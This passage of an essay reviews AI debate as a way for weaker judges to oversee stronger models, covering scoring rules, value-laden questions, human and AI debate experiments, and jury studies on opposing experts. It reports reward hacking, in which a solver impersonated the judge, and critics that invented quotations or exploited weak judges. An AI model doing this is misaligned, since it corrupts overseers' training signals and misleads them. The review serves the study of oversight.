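In this model, the debaters answer with probabilities instead of yes or no. If Alice answers *a*, Bob answers *c* and the judge's final belief is *b*, Alice receives

|*b* − *c*| − |*b* − *a*|

and Bob receives the negative of that. With a final belief of 0.55, an Alice who answered 0.55 gains 0.35 against a Bob who answered 0.90. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the pieces of evidence are independent, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the probability that the judge will reach. An equilibrium is a state in which neither can gain by changing their answer alone. So the rule does discourage exaggerated answers. However, it rewards agreement with the judge, and the judge in this model makes no mistakes. If confident prose can move a real judge to 70%,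 debaters trained under this rule would learn to answer 70%.

### Defending "the evidence does not settle it"

Experimenters could instead have one debater argue that the evidence does not settle the question. Alice would argue that the lower limit reduces injuries, and Bob would argue that nobody can tell from these eleven studies. Whether the evidence settles the question can have a ground truth even when the original question has none. The experimenters would have to define "settled", perhaps as a probability above 90% or below 10%, and choose the studies themselves. By that standard Bob is correct, and he can also be sincere and candid, as he has no study to hide. Half of the debates would need evidence that does settle the question, because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by always picking the debater who says it does not.

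In Irving and colleagues' vacation debate, Alice could try to win by admitting ignorance and arguing that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but they might not notice the opposite error, in which a debater gives a firm answer that the evidence doesn't justify and the opponent can't win by pointing this out. An experiment with a chosen set of studies could measure both errors.

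A debate can also fail to settle a question that the evidence does settle. Kovařík and Carey's example amounts to asking whether an odd or even number of switches are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. The debaters can see all the switches, but the judge's estimate stays at 50% until every switch is revealed. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal them all, both do best by answering 50%, even though they know the truth. A verdict of "unsettled" should therefore specify whether the council needs more research or just a longer debate.

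The council may also be unable to stay neutral by waiting. Irving and Askell argue that inaction is usually a safe fallback for an AI system that recognises its uncertainty, but they concede that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. If the council does nothing, the limit stays at 30, which is what Bob argued for in the original debate.

### Fuzzy tasks

Some factual questions are hard to score because nobody has clear criteria for a good answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these fuzzy tasks. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. People easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even if they can't say exactly how. The worrying ones, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, are those on which human judgement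 is systematically flawed.

Their examples come from AI safety research, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. A fuzzy task therefore need not be value-laden. People with the same values could also disagree about how much a trial in one city reveals about streets in another, which is a fuzzy question too.

Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why debate may not work on such tasks. The first is that splitting a fuzzy question can produce parts that are also fuzzy and on which experts still disagree. Splitting still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but whether they do is an open question. The second is that pieces of evidence can have related errors, which prover-estimator debate cannot detect either. Ten independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability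 of 50% to about 86%, but if all ten rely on the same faulty police records, they might justify little more than 55%. The judge could then be 30 percentage points too confident even if both debaters described every study accurately.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible solutions on tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't, or on research problems that were solved only after the AI system's training data ended. Either would work for traffic studies, but neither carries over easily to the question of how much delay a prevented injury is worth. No later experiment will settle that question, and treating moral philosophers' verdicts as ground truth assumes that the philosophers are right.

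### Separating the facts from the values

For the full policy question, suppose the best estimate is now that the lower limit would prevent two serious injuries a year and add 60,000 hours in total to drivers' travel time. A debate could test some parts of the case for the lower limit much more directly than others.

| Part of the question | Example | What a debate could test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | The change would prevent two serious injuries a year. | Whether the studies support that figure |
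| Claim about opinion | Most residents want the lower limit. | Whether a sound survey found this |
| Value premise | People who create a risk should bear the cost of reducing it. | What else this implies, and whether the judge accepts that too |
| Weighing | Preventing one injury is worth 30,000 hours of delay. | Whether the judge accepts similar trade-offs elsewhere |

The claim about opinion is factual, though it is easy to mistake for a value premise. A survey can establish what residents want, but someone still has to decide whether the council should follow the majority. Sometimes, though, the local norm is itself the answer. Irving and Askell give the example of a game where one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. What counts as a fair return may differ between communities, and researchers can find out by asking experienced players what the second player *should*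 give back.

For the value premise and the weighing, a debate can mainly test consistency. If the resident once supported a pedestrian crossing that meant 50,000 lost hours per injury prevented, Alice can ask why 30,000 is now too much. The resident could then support the lower limit or decide that the crossing was a mistake. The resident can't consistently keep both old opinions, but consistency doesn't determine which one to give up.

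The split also shows when the factual debate matters. Suppose plausible estimates range from one to four injuries prevented a year, which works out to between 15,000 and 60,000 hours for each injury prevented. A judge who would accept 100,000 hours should support the change wherever the true figure falls in that range, and a judge who would accept only 5,000 should oppose it. Better evidence can change the verdict only for judges whose limit lies within the range. If an experimenter found that debates about the facts hardly moved anyone, the judges might have ignored the evidence, or their values might have put their limits outside the range.

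Courts have procedures for separating some of these parts, but the separation is never complete. Even the factual premise in the table contains a judgement about which injuries are serious, and Bob could halve Alice's figure by arguing that a broken wrist doesn't count.

Researchers can sometimes test debate when people agree on only some of the relevant values. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name significantly affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate to a similar task and checking whether the name's effect shrinks. This would reveal one kind of bias without requiring researchers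 to know the right decisions, although judges who ignore the name could still decide badly for other reasons.

### Whether there has to be a moral truth

Philosophers disagree about whether a question like how much weight to give 30,000 hours of delay has an answer that is true regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral realists believe it does, and on their view one side of the speed-limit debate may be correct even if nobody can ever verify it. Proposals for supervising AI systems vary widely in how much they depend on such answers existing.

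UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the errors of human supervisors, assumes that an AI system's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", for instance because their consequences may be unambiguously good or bad. It lists moral blind spots as a source of human error, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning. The assumption is harmless for computer code that either runs or crashes, but for the question of where to set the speed limit, it requires a moral truth or at least a standard that everyone accepts. Without one, nobody can tell a moral blind spot from a difference of opinion.

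The safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs no moral truths, because it excludes value judgements. It covers only AI research, where they expect people to make fewer systematic errors and moral or emotional bias to be less common. This seems a reasonable way to begin, but AI research still requires plenty of judgement. For example, they would ask debaters whether a research paper is informative about the original question, which is a fuzzy task. They also concede that good research taste may be hard to defend by deductive argument.

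In the forum version, UK AISI suggests letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. This rule would be harder to apply to questions about values. Bob could object that the resident is biased about child safety because they are a parent, while the resident might think they see the danger clearly because they are a parent.

Irving and Askell, by contrast, want researchers to study value-laden questions with human judges. They would start with questions whose answers are known and work up to harder ones, possibly with experts in ethics as debaters. They take no position on whether anything is objectively good, because developers could not use objective goodness as a training target even if it existed, and their programme needs only answers that people would endorse on reflection. Some experimenters have since staged debates on moral questions.

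But Irving and Askell doubt that reflective endorsement is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of reasoning and other processes. They also expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing however much they reflect. If, after reflection, one resident would accept 100,000 hours per injury and another only 5,000, Alice is on the honest side when the first resident judges and Bob is when the second does. The two judges should then reach opposite verdicts, whereas on a factual question opposite verdicts would mean that one of them had made a mistake. Irving and Askell think an AI system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

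### Whether people know the rules of moral argument

Richard_Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, compares debate to Go. If two very strong players play out a position, the result is good evidence about the many other games they could have played from it. Similarly, one line of argument between strong debaters could be evidence about all the arguments they left out.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, objected that people know the rules of Go and how to score the result, so they need help only with searching through an enormous number of possible games. For debate to help with moral questions in the same way, people would have to recognise a good moral argument as reliably as they recognise a legal move. If they have exploitable weaknesses, strong debaters will find them. Developers could try to correct those weaknesses first, but then any success would be due mainly to the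 corrections rather than to debate. Steiner added that no stone in Go can change the layout of the board so that the opponent can't win. An argument might do something similar. If Bob persuades the resident to see the speed limit as an attack on personal freedom, Alice's evidence about injuries may no longer matter much to the resident.

Steiner objects that people may judge differently from how they would want to judge. That would be a problem even if there were no moral truths beyond what people would endorse on reflection.

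Two of the replies proposed other uses for debate instead of defending it on moral questions. Rafael Harth suggested training debaters on physics or mathematics and eventually asking them for a provably secure way to align AI systems. Steiner answered that defining "align" is itself a moral question, and that even with an agreed definition, some style of argument might win by what people would consider cheating. Ngo was more interested in using debaters to find promising training methods, many of which Ngo expected to be safe, than in having them certify a finished system.

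In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved to cope with human persuaders and would fail under a much more powerful search. Yudkowsky compared this to early search engines, where pages that often mentioned "omelet" tended to contain recipes until spammers filled their own pages with the word. Richard_Ngo largely agreed, but hoped that debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments, and would fail only after it had helped researchers find something better.

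Ngo's post also sets a lower standard for debate. The reasoning only needs to be reliable enough to detect catastrophes, which is much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. This may be the best defence of using debate where values are involved, because even two residents who will never agree about a speed limit of 20 miles per hour would probably both reject a limit of 90.

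## What AI debate experiments show on questions with known answers

The first experiments that scored judges against known answers were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading these arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about equally well whether or not they saw any arguments.

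### Stories that only the debaters can read

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with questions from the same collection. Their debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued over stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed.

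Consultancy looks even worse under the study's scoring rule, which rewards confidence in the right answer and subtracts points for each extra round. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who declared even odds and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so judges in consultancies would, on average, have scored higher by ignoring the consultant.

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than the human debaters did, and often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also less successful at deceiving judges. Human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of the sessions where they had to defend a wrong answer, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

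Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 arguments for each turn and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. People and AI models judged the debates, again without seeing the story.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
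| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges' confidence in this experiment was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In debates where they only read the transcript, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. When a judge got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were limiting accuracy, and found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

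### Why hiding the text matters

Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and the honest debater quotes the line in which the captain sees a distress signal. The quote gives the decisive fact to a judge who can't read the story, but it only saves time for a judge who can.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that hiding the text from the judge explains part of the difference between the early failures and the later successes. They count the experiments by Parrish and colleagues among those in which the judge could see the text. Debate over a hidden story may succeed largely because the debaters find evidence for the judge, even if the judge gets no better at checking arguments. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of rounds and the debaters' experience, so hidden text is probably not the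 whole explanation.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate more directly in 2024, using nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when answering alone, but all of them did better still when given the article. Debate helped much less when nothing was hidden. On text-only questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, became less accurate. Gemini Pro 1.5 also became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself, perhaps because the debaters could tell it little that it didn't already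 know.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at consultants who defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the hidden-article questions, these consultants were right 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed them would have scored 88%. Judges tended to believe them, even when they were wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but it also made them reject more right ones, and on the hidden-article questions their overall accuracy fell.

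The best kind of judge depends on the purpose. Someone who just wants an answer may do best to trust a consultant that is usually right. A developer using the verdicts for training has more reason to want a judge that catches errors, because every wrong answer the judge accepts trains the model to repeat it.

### How much the replies add

Most of the measured benefit of debate seems to come simply from hearing both sides, although the theoretical case for debate relies on replies that narrow the dispute.

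*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of having the two sides respond to each other. Its AI debaters learned by arguing against copies of themselves about stories hidden from the judge. In one comparison condition, double consultancy, the judge hears from a consultant for each answer, but the consultants never respond to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate therefore beat a single consultant by nine points on both sets of questions, and hearing the other side accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones.

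Other experiments support the same conclusion. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy. Human judges may benefit more from replies. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could rebut the other.

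### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. In their 2026 experiments, one AI model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one in which a consultant defended its own solution.

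The experiment used five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, most of the gain came from better recognition of wrong solutions. Further rounds after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

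In the successful pairs, unlike the others, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the consultant. With a critic present, that fell to 31%, as the judge started summarising the disagreement instead of investigating it.

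Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, the second condition is a useful warning that an opponent can make a judge less careful if the judge assumes the opponent has done the checking.

### What happens when verdicts train the debaters

None of these results shows what debaters would learn from a long series of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues studied this in a 2026 experiment in which a weaker model judged solutions to mathematics problems and its votes served as the training rewards.

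Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the correct answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). A solver that learned directly from the correct answers reached 77.3%.

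The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

However, the critic did not become especially honest. In some versions it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only when the solver lost. Many of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. The critic often invented quotations from the solution when the judge was deliberately weakened. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, so replies may matter more when the judge is weak or the debaters have learned to exploit it.

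Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic made slow progress, although in a separate test it readily learned to classify the solutions correctly itself. Knowing the answer and getting a judge to accept it are evidently different abilities, so a debater who knows the answer may still lose.

Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had less favourable results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce such exploitation by default unless developers restrict the debaters, as they themselves did by limiting the length of criticisms.

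### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have strong feelings about an obscure science fiction story, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently when judges start with firm views or when the issue is political or ethical.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility with 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with scientific articles. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 judges with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The judges said whether they thought a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems had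 relevant sources to cite. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 448 debates and 448 consultancies remained.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate therefore left mainstream judges 15.2 points more accurate than consultancy did, and sceptics 4.7 points more accurate. That 4.7-point advantage could easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped mainstream judges most, but the gap between the groups comes from the effect of consultancy. When a mainstream judge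 began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people who distrust official experts are also harder for an AI consultant to mislead, although a statistical test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive.

A judge's initial confidence may matter more than the judge's group. Among judges who started a debate with the wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence changed to the right one, compared with 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Debate did better at keeping judges who were already right from changing their answers. Only 13.1% of the judges who were confident and correct changed to the wrong answer, half the rate in consultancy.

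The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general outlook did little to predict whether they would get a claim right. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong opinions about the pandemic, but many of the claims these people judged may not have challenged those opinions much. A sceptic can readily accept, for example, that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones.

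### Making the belief and the truth conflict

Carro and colleagues built that conflict into their questions. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. For each subject, they then wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, with the false one fitting the false belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed should find it plausible that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The true statement in that pair is that the policy constrained an existing market.

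About half of the human judges held the false general belief. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Unlike Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues gave each judge only one debate, so judges could not apply what they had learned from an earlier one.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant improvement, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. These results are encouraging, but the final accuracy with debate is low. Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

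A second group read debates before discussing them with other judges. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the two groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Judges whose final confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same subject after the debate. For example, a judge who had read about US policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carried over to related questions. It may have, but accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and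 the comparison between matching and related questions is too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

AI judges gave much less consistent results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so these models had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

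Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to adopt either the true or the false general belief. When the judges were assigned the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret as evidence about prejudice. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its view if given sufficiently strong reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may have been following the instruction to role-play.

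Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result from a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and after debates it reached 78.5% accuracy, against 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the instructions in the two experiments may have differed in how strongly they overrode what the models already knew. Neither result justifies treating a model with an assigned opinion as a substitute for a person who holds that opinion.

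### When the belief is that the AI is usually right

A judge may have no view about the question but still expect the AI system to know the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position. Their main experiment tested whether AI-written suggestions for research helped people check an AI system's answer; it did not test debate.

The 106 participants answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first saw GPT-4's answer and learned that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate. The participants' final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

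The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But they often had little chance of finding such evidence. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

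In a smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues did include a minimal form of debate. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and some also read one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, participants who only talked to it 69%, and those who also read the arguments 73%. The arguments may have helped a little, but neither group was more accurate than the model alone.

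That standard is hard to beat because a judge can lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching errors. Suppose an AI system answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who catches 10 of its 25 errors but rejects 12 of its correct answers ends up with 73. Ordinary consultancy hides this problem because it assigns the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had outperformed judges advised by a leading model that chose its own answer. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues didn't test this either, because it also assigned the consultant's answer.

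Debate may protect against this kind of deference if both debaters are copies of the same model, because the judge can't use the model's reputation to decide which one to believe. This doesn't work if the judge has already seen the model's own answer or can guess it. For example, someone judging whether a model is safe to release may assume that the model would say yes, and that such a capable model is probably right.

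### From contested facts to values

People bring their politics and their trust in institutions to the COVID-19 claims, as they do to value-laden questions. But Rahman and colleagues screened for claims that could be verified with reliable sources, which tends to remove underdetermined questions. None of the claims was about what anyone ought to do.

Suppose a primary school is deciding whether to make pupils wear surgical masks during an outbreak. The experiments give some reason to expect that debate would help parents, even those who dislike masks, judge how much better surgical masks are than cloth ones, as long as the debaters can cite good sources. The experiments give no evidence on whether debate would help parents decide how much protection justifies making six-year-olds cover their faces all day.

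Verified quotations are also much less useful to debaters on value-laden questions than on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only when debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge would never know. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk when a question is subjective than when it is mathematical.

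The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified are also hard to test in the school's case. They could run the programs to measure whether a critic was better than the judge at recognising correct ones, but there is no such test for the school's decision.

The COVID-19 experiment also shows why researchers should be careful about measuring persuasion instead of accuracy. Mainstream judges changed their answers in 38.3% of consultancies and 24.1% of debates, but 22.9% of their consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Without an answer key, Rahman and colleagues could not have seen this, and consultancy might have looked like the better way to open people's minds.

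## What jurors do when experts contradict each other

In most trials, nobody can ever check whether the jury was right, so US courts rely partly on opposing experts to expose each other's mistakes. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The justices told trial judges to keep out unreliable science but expected other safeguards to limit the harm if some got through. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, these were cross-examination, jury instructions on the burden of proof, and contradictory evidence, perhaps from an opposing expert.

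The safeguards matter because screening often fails. In one experiment the article describes, trial judges were as willing to admit a badly designed study as a good one. Jurors often miss the same flaws when nobody points them out, and cross-examination helps only sometimes. An opposing expert, who has the same job as the second debater in an AI debate, ought to do better because they know the subject and have a reason to look for mistakes.

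### Doubting one expert or doubting both

Suppose jurors who hear a single expert rate the expert's research at 6 out of 10, whether it is sound or flawed. An opposing expert then explains any flaws. If the rating falls to 3 for flawed research and stays at 6 for sound research, the jurors have become better at telling the two apart, which psychologists call sensitization. If both ratings fall to 4, the jurors have only become more sceptical. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes with an experiment that uses only flawed research, because the rating falls either way.

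Levett and Kovera used both kinds of research in a 2008 experiment, which Scobie (2018) describes in *Considering Forensic Science*. Mock jurors read the transcript of a child abuse trial in which an expert for the defence testified, citing a single study, that leading questions make children's accounts less accurate. In one version the study was sound. It had a control group and was counterbalanced, meaning that the researchers varied which events they asked leading questions about, so that one especially memorable event couldn't distort the result. In other versions the study lacked one of these protections.

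The prosecution then called either no expert, an expert who ignored the study's method, or an expert who discussed it. The last explained why control groups and counterbalancing matter, and admitted that the study was sound when it was.

Any opposing expert made jurors see the defence expert as less credible and less trustworthy, and made them convict more often. It didn't matter whether the opposing expert discussed the study's method or whether the method was flawed. The opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical but did not sensitize them to flaws in the method. If the Court's assumption were right, jurors who heard an expert discuss the method would have doubted the flawed study but not the sound one.

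Convictions rose because the defence needed its expert more than the prosecution did. If the first expert had testified for the prosecution, the same scepticism would have produced more acquittals. Scepticism towards both experts therefore favours the side that relies less on its own. A judge in an AI debate still has to pick one of two assigned answers, and a judge who discounts both debaters will probably fall back on a prior belief.

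The effects were small, though. By Scobie's figures, the opposing expert accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in how trustworthy jurors found the defence expert, and 1% in how they rated the research. Scobie also notes that every juror heard the defence expert, so the experiment can't show how much that expert influenced them.

### Why a second expert makes jurors doubt the first

In a 2009 experiment, Levett and Kovera tested two possible reasons for jurors' scepticism. Jurors might take disagreement between the experts as a sign that scientists in general did not accept the research, or they might conclude that the experts were "hired guns" who would say whatever their side paid for. The experiment used the case of a woman suing over sexual harassment at work, whose expert presented a study of how men behave after seeing sexualised advertisements. The sound version of the study included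 a comparison group of men who watched advertisements that concentrated on the products, while the flawed version had no comparison group.

Jurors who heard an opposing expert thought the research was less widely accepted, and this made them less likely to believe that harassment had occurred. This happened whether or not the research was sound. Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence*, a summary of the laboratory's research, that the jurors' scepticism came partly from seeing experts as hired guns and partly from the apparent lack of agreement among scientists. The Association for Psychological Science article mentions only the lack of agreement.

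Jurors also showed some sensitization, giving the research its lowest ratings when it was flawed and the opposing expert said so. But this explained only about 2% of the variation in how strong they thought the evidence was, and it didn't affect the outcome of the trial.

Disagreement between two experts is evidence of a divided field when the experts are picked at random, but not when each side picks its own. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists accept a method and 5 reject it. Two specialists picked at random would disagree about 10% of the time, compared with about half the time if the field were evenly split. But a lawyer who wants a critic needs to find only one of the five. Jurors will hear one specialist on each side whether the field is split 95 to 5 or evenly, so they can't tell from the disagreement which is true. An AI debate with assigned answers is an extreme case, because one debater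 will dispute the other's answer even on a question that simple arithmetic can settle, such as whether 1,001 is prime.

But an expert whom nobody opposes may deserve extra trust. If the other side had the money and motive to hire a critic and didn't, perhaps it couldn't find one. So jurors may be right to believe an expert less once an opponent appears, but in these experiments they mistakenly discounted sound and flawed research by about the same amount.

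In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tried to redesign the opposing expert's testimony to counteract the effects of jurors' attitudes and experts' credentials. The changes showed some promise in a simulated murder trial, but not enough for Levett to recommend them without more research.

### When the second expert does help

Scobie was more optimistic about opposing experts and tested them on evidence with well-known problems. In a simulated trial for armed robbery, a prosecution expert compared a robber's face on surveillance footage with photographs of the accused. The expert concluded in the first study that they showed the same person, and in the second only that they were very similar. Some participants also read testimony from a defence expert, who objected that the prosecution expert had known the man was a suspect, that nobody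 had given a second opinion, and that no data showed how common such facial measurements were.

| Share of guilty verdicts | No face-comparison expert | Prosecution expert only | Both experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobie's first study | 16.7% | 56.2% | 34.3% |
| Scobie's second study | 21.3% | 54.1% | 26.9% |

If the face comparison was worthless, jurors should have convicted at the same rate as without it. The defence expert removed a little over half of the prosecution expert's effect on convictions in the first study and more than four-fifths in the second.

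Scobie also asked participants how reliable they thought the face-comparison method was. In the first study, the defence expert lowered the average rating from 26.7 to 22.9 out of 42, and participants who gave lower ratings convicted less often. Once Scobie controlled for these ratings, the defence expert had little further effect on verdicts. The pattern was the same in the second study. Opposing testimony seems to have changed verdicts mainly by making the method seem less reliable, as the Supreme Court had hoped.

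These results are weaker evidence for the Court's assumption than they appear. Only 67 people in the first study heard any expert, and the fall from 56.2% to 34.3% could be due to chance, although the larger second study makes that less likely. Participants also gave their verdicts and ratings after reading the same transcript, so some may have rated the method to match a verdict they had already reached. The most serious problem is that the face comparison was flawed in every version, so neither study could test for sensitization, as Scobie acknowledges for the first. Jurors who understood the criticisms and jurors who simply distrusted both experts would both have had reason to acquit, because the prosecution had the burden of proof.

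Participants' written explanations suggest that both happened. One participant, who had worked in graphic design, focused on the point about low-quality footage, and others worried that there was no second opinion. But some dismissed the defence expert as loyal to the accused, or complained that the expert had not analysed the images independently.

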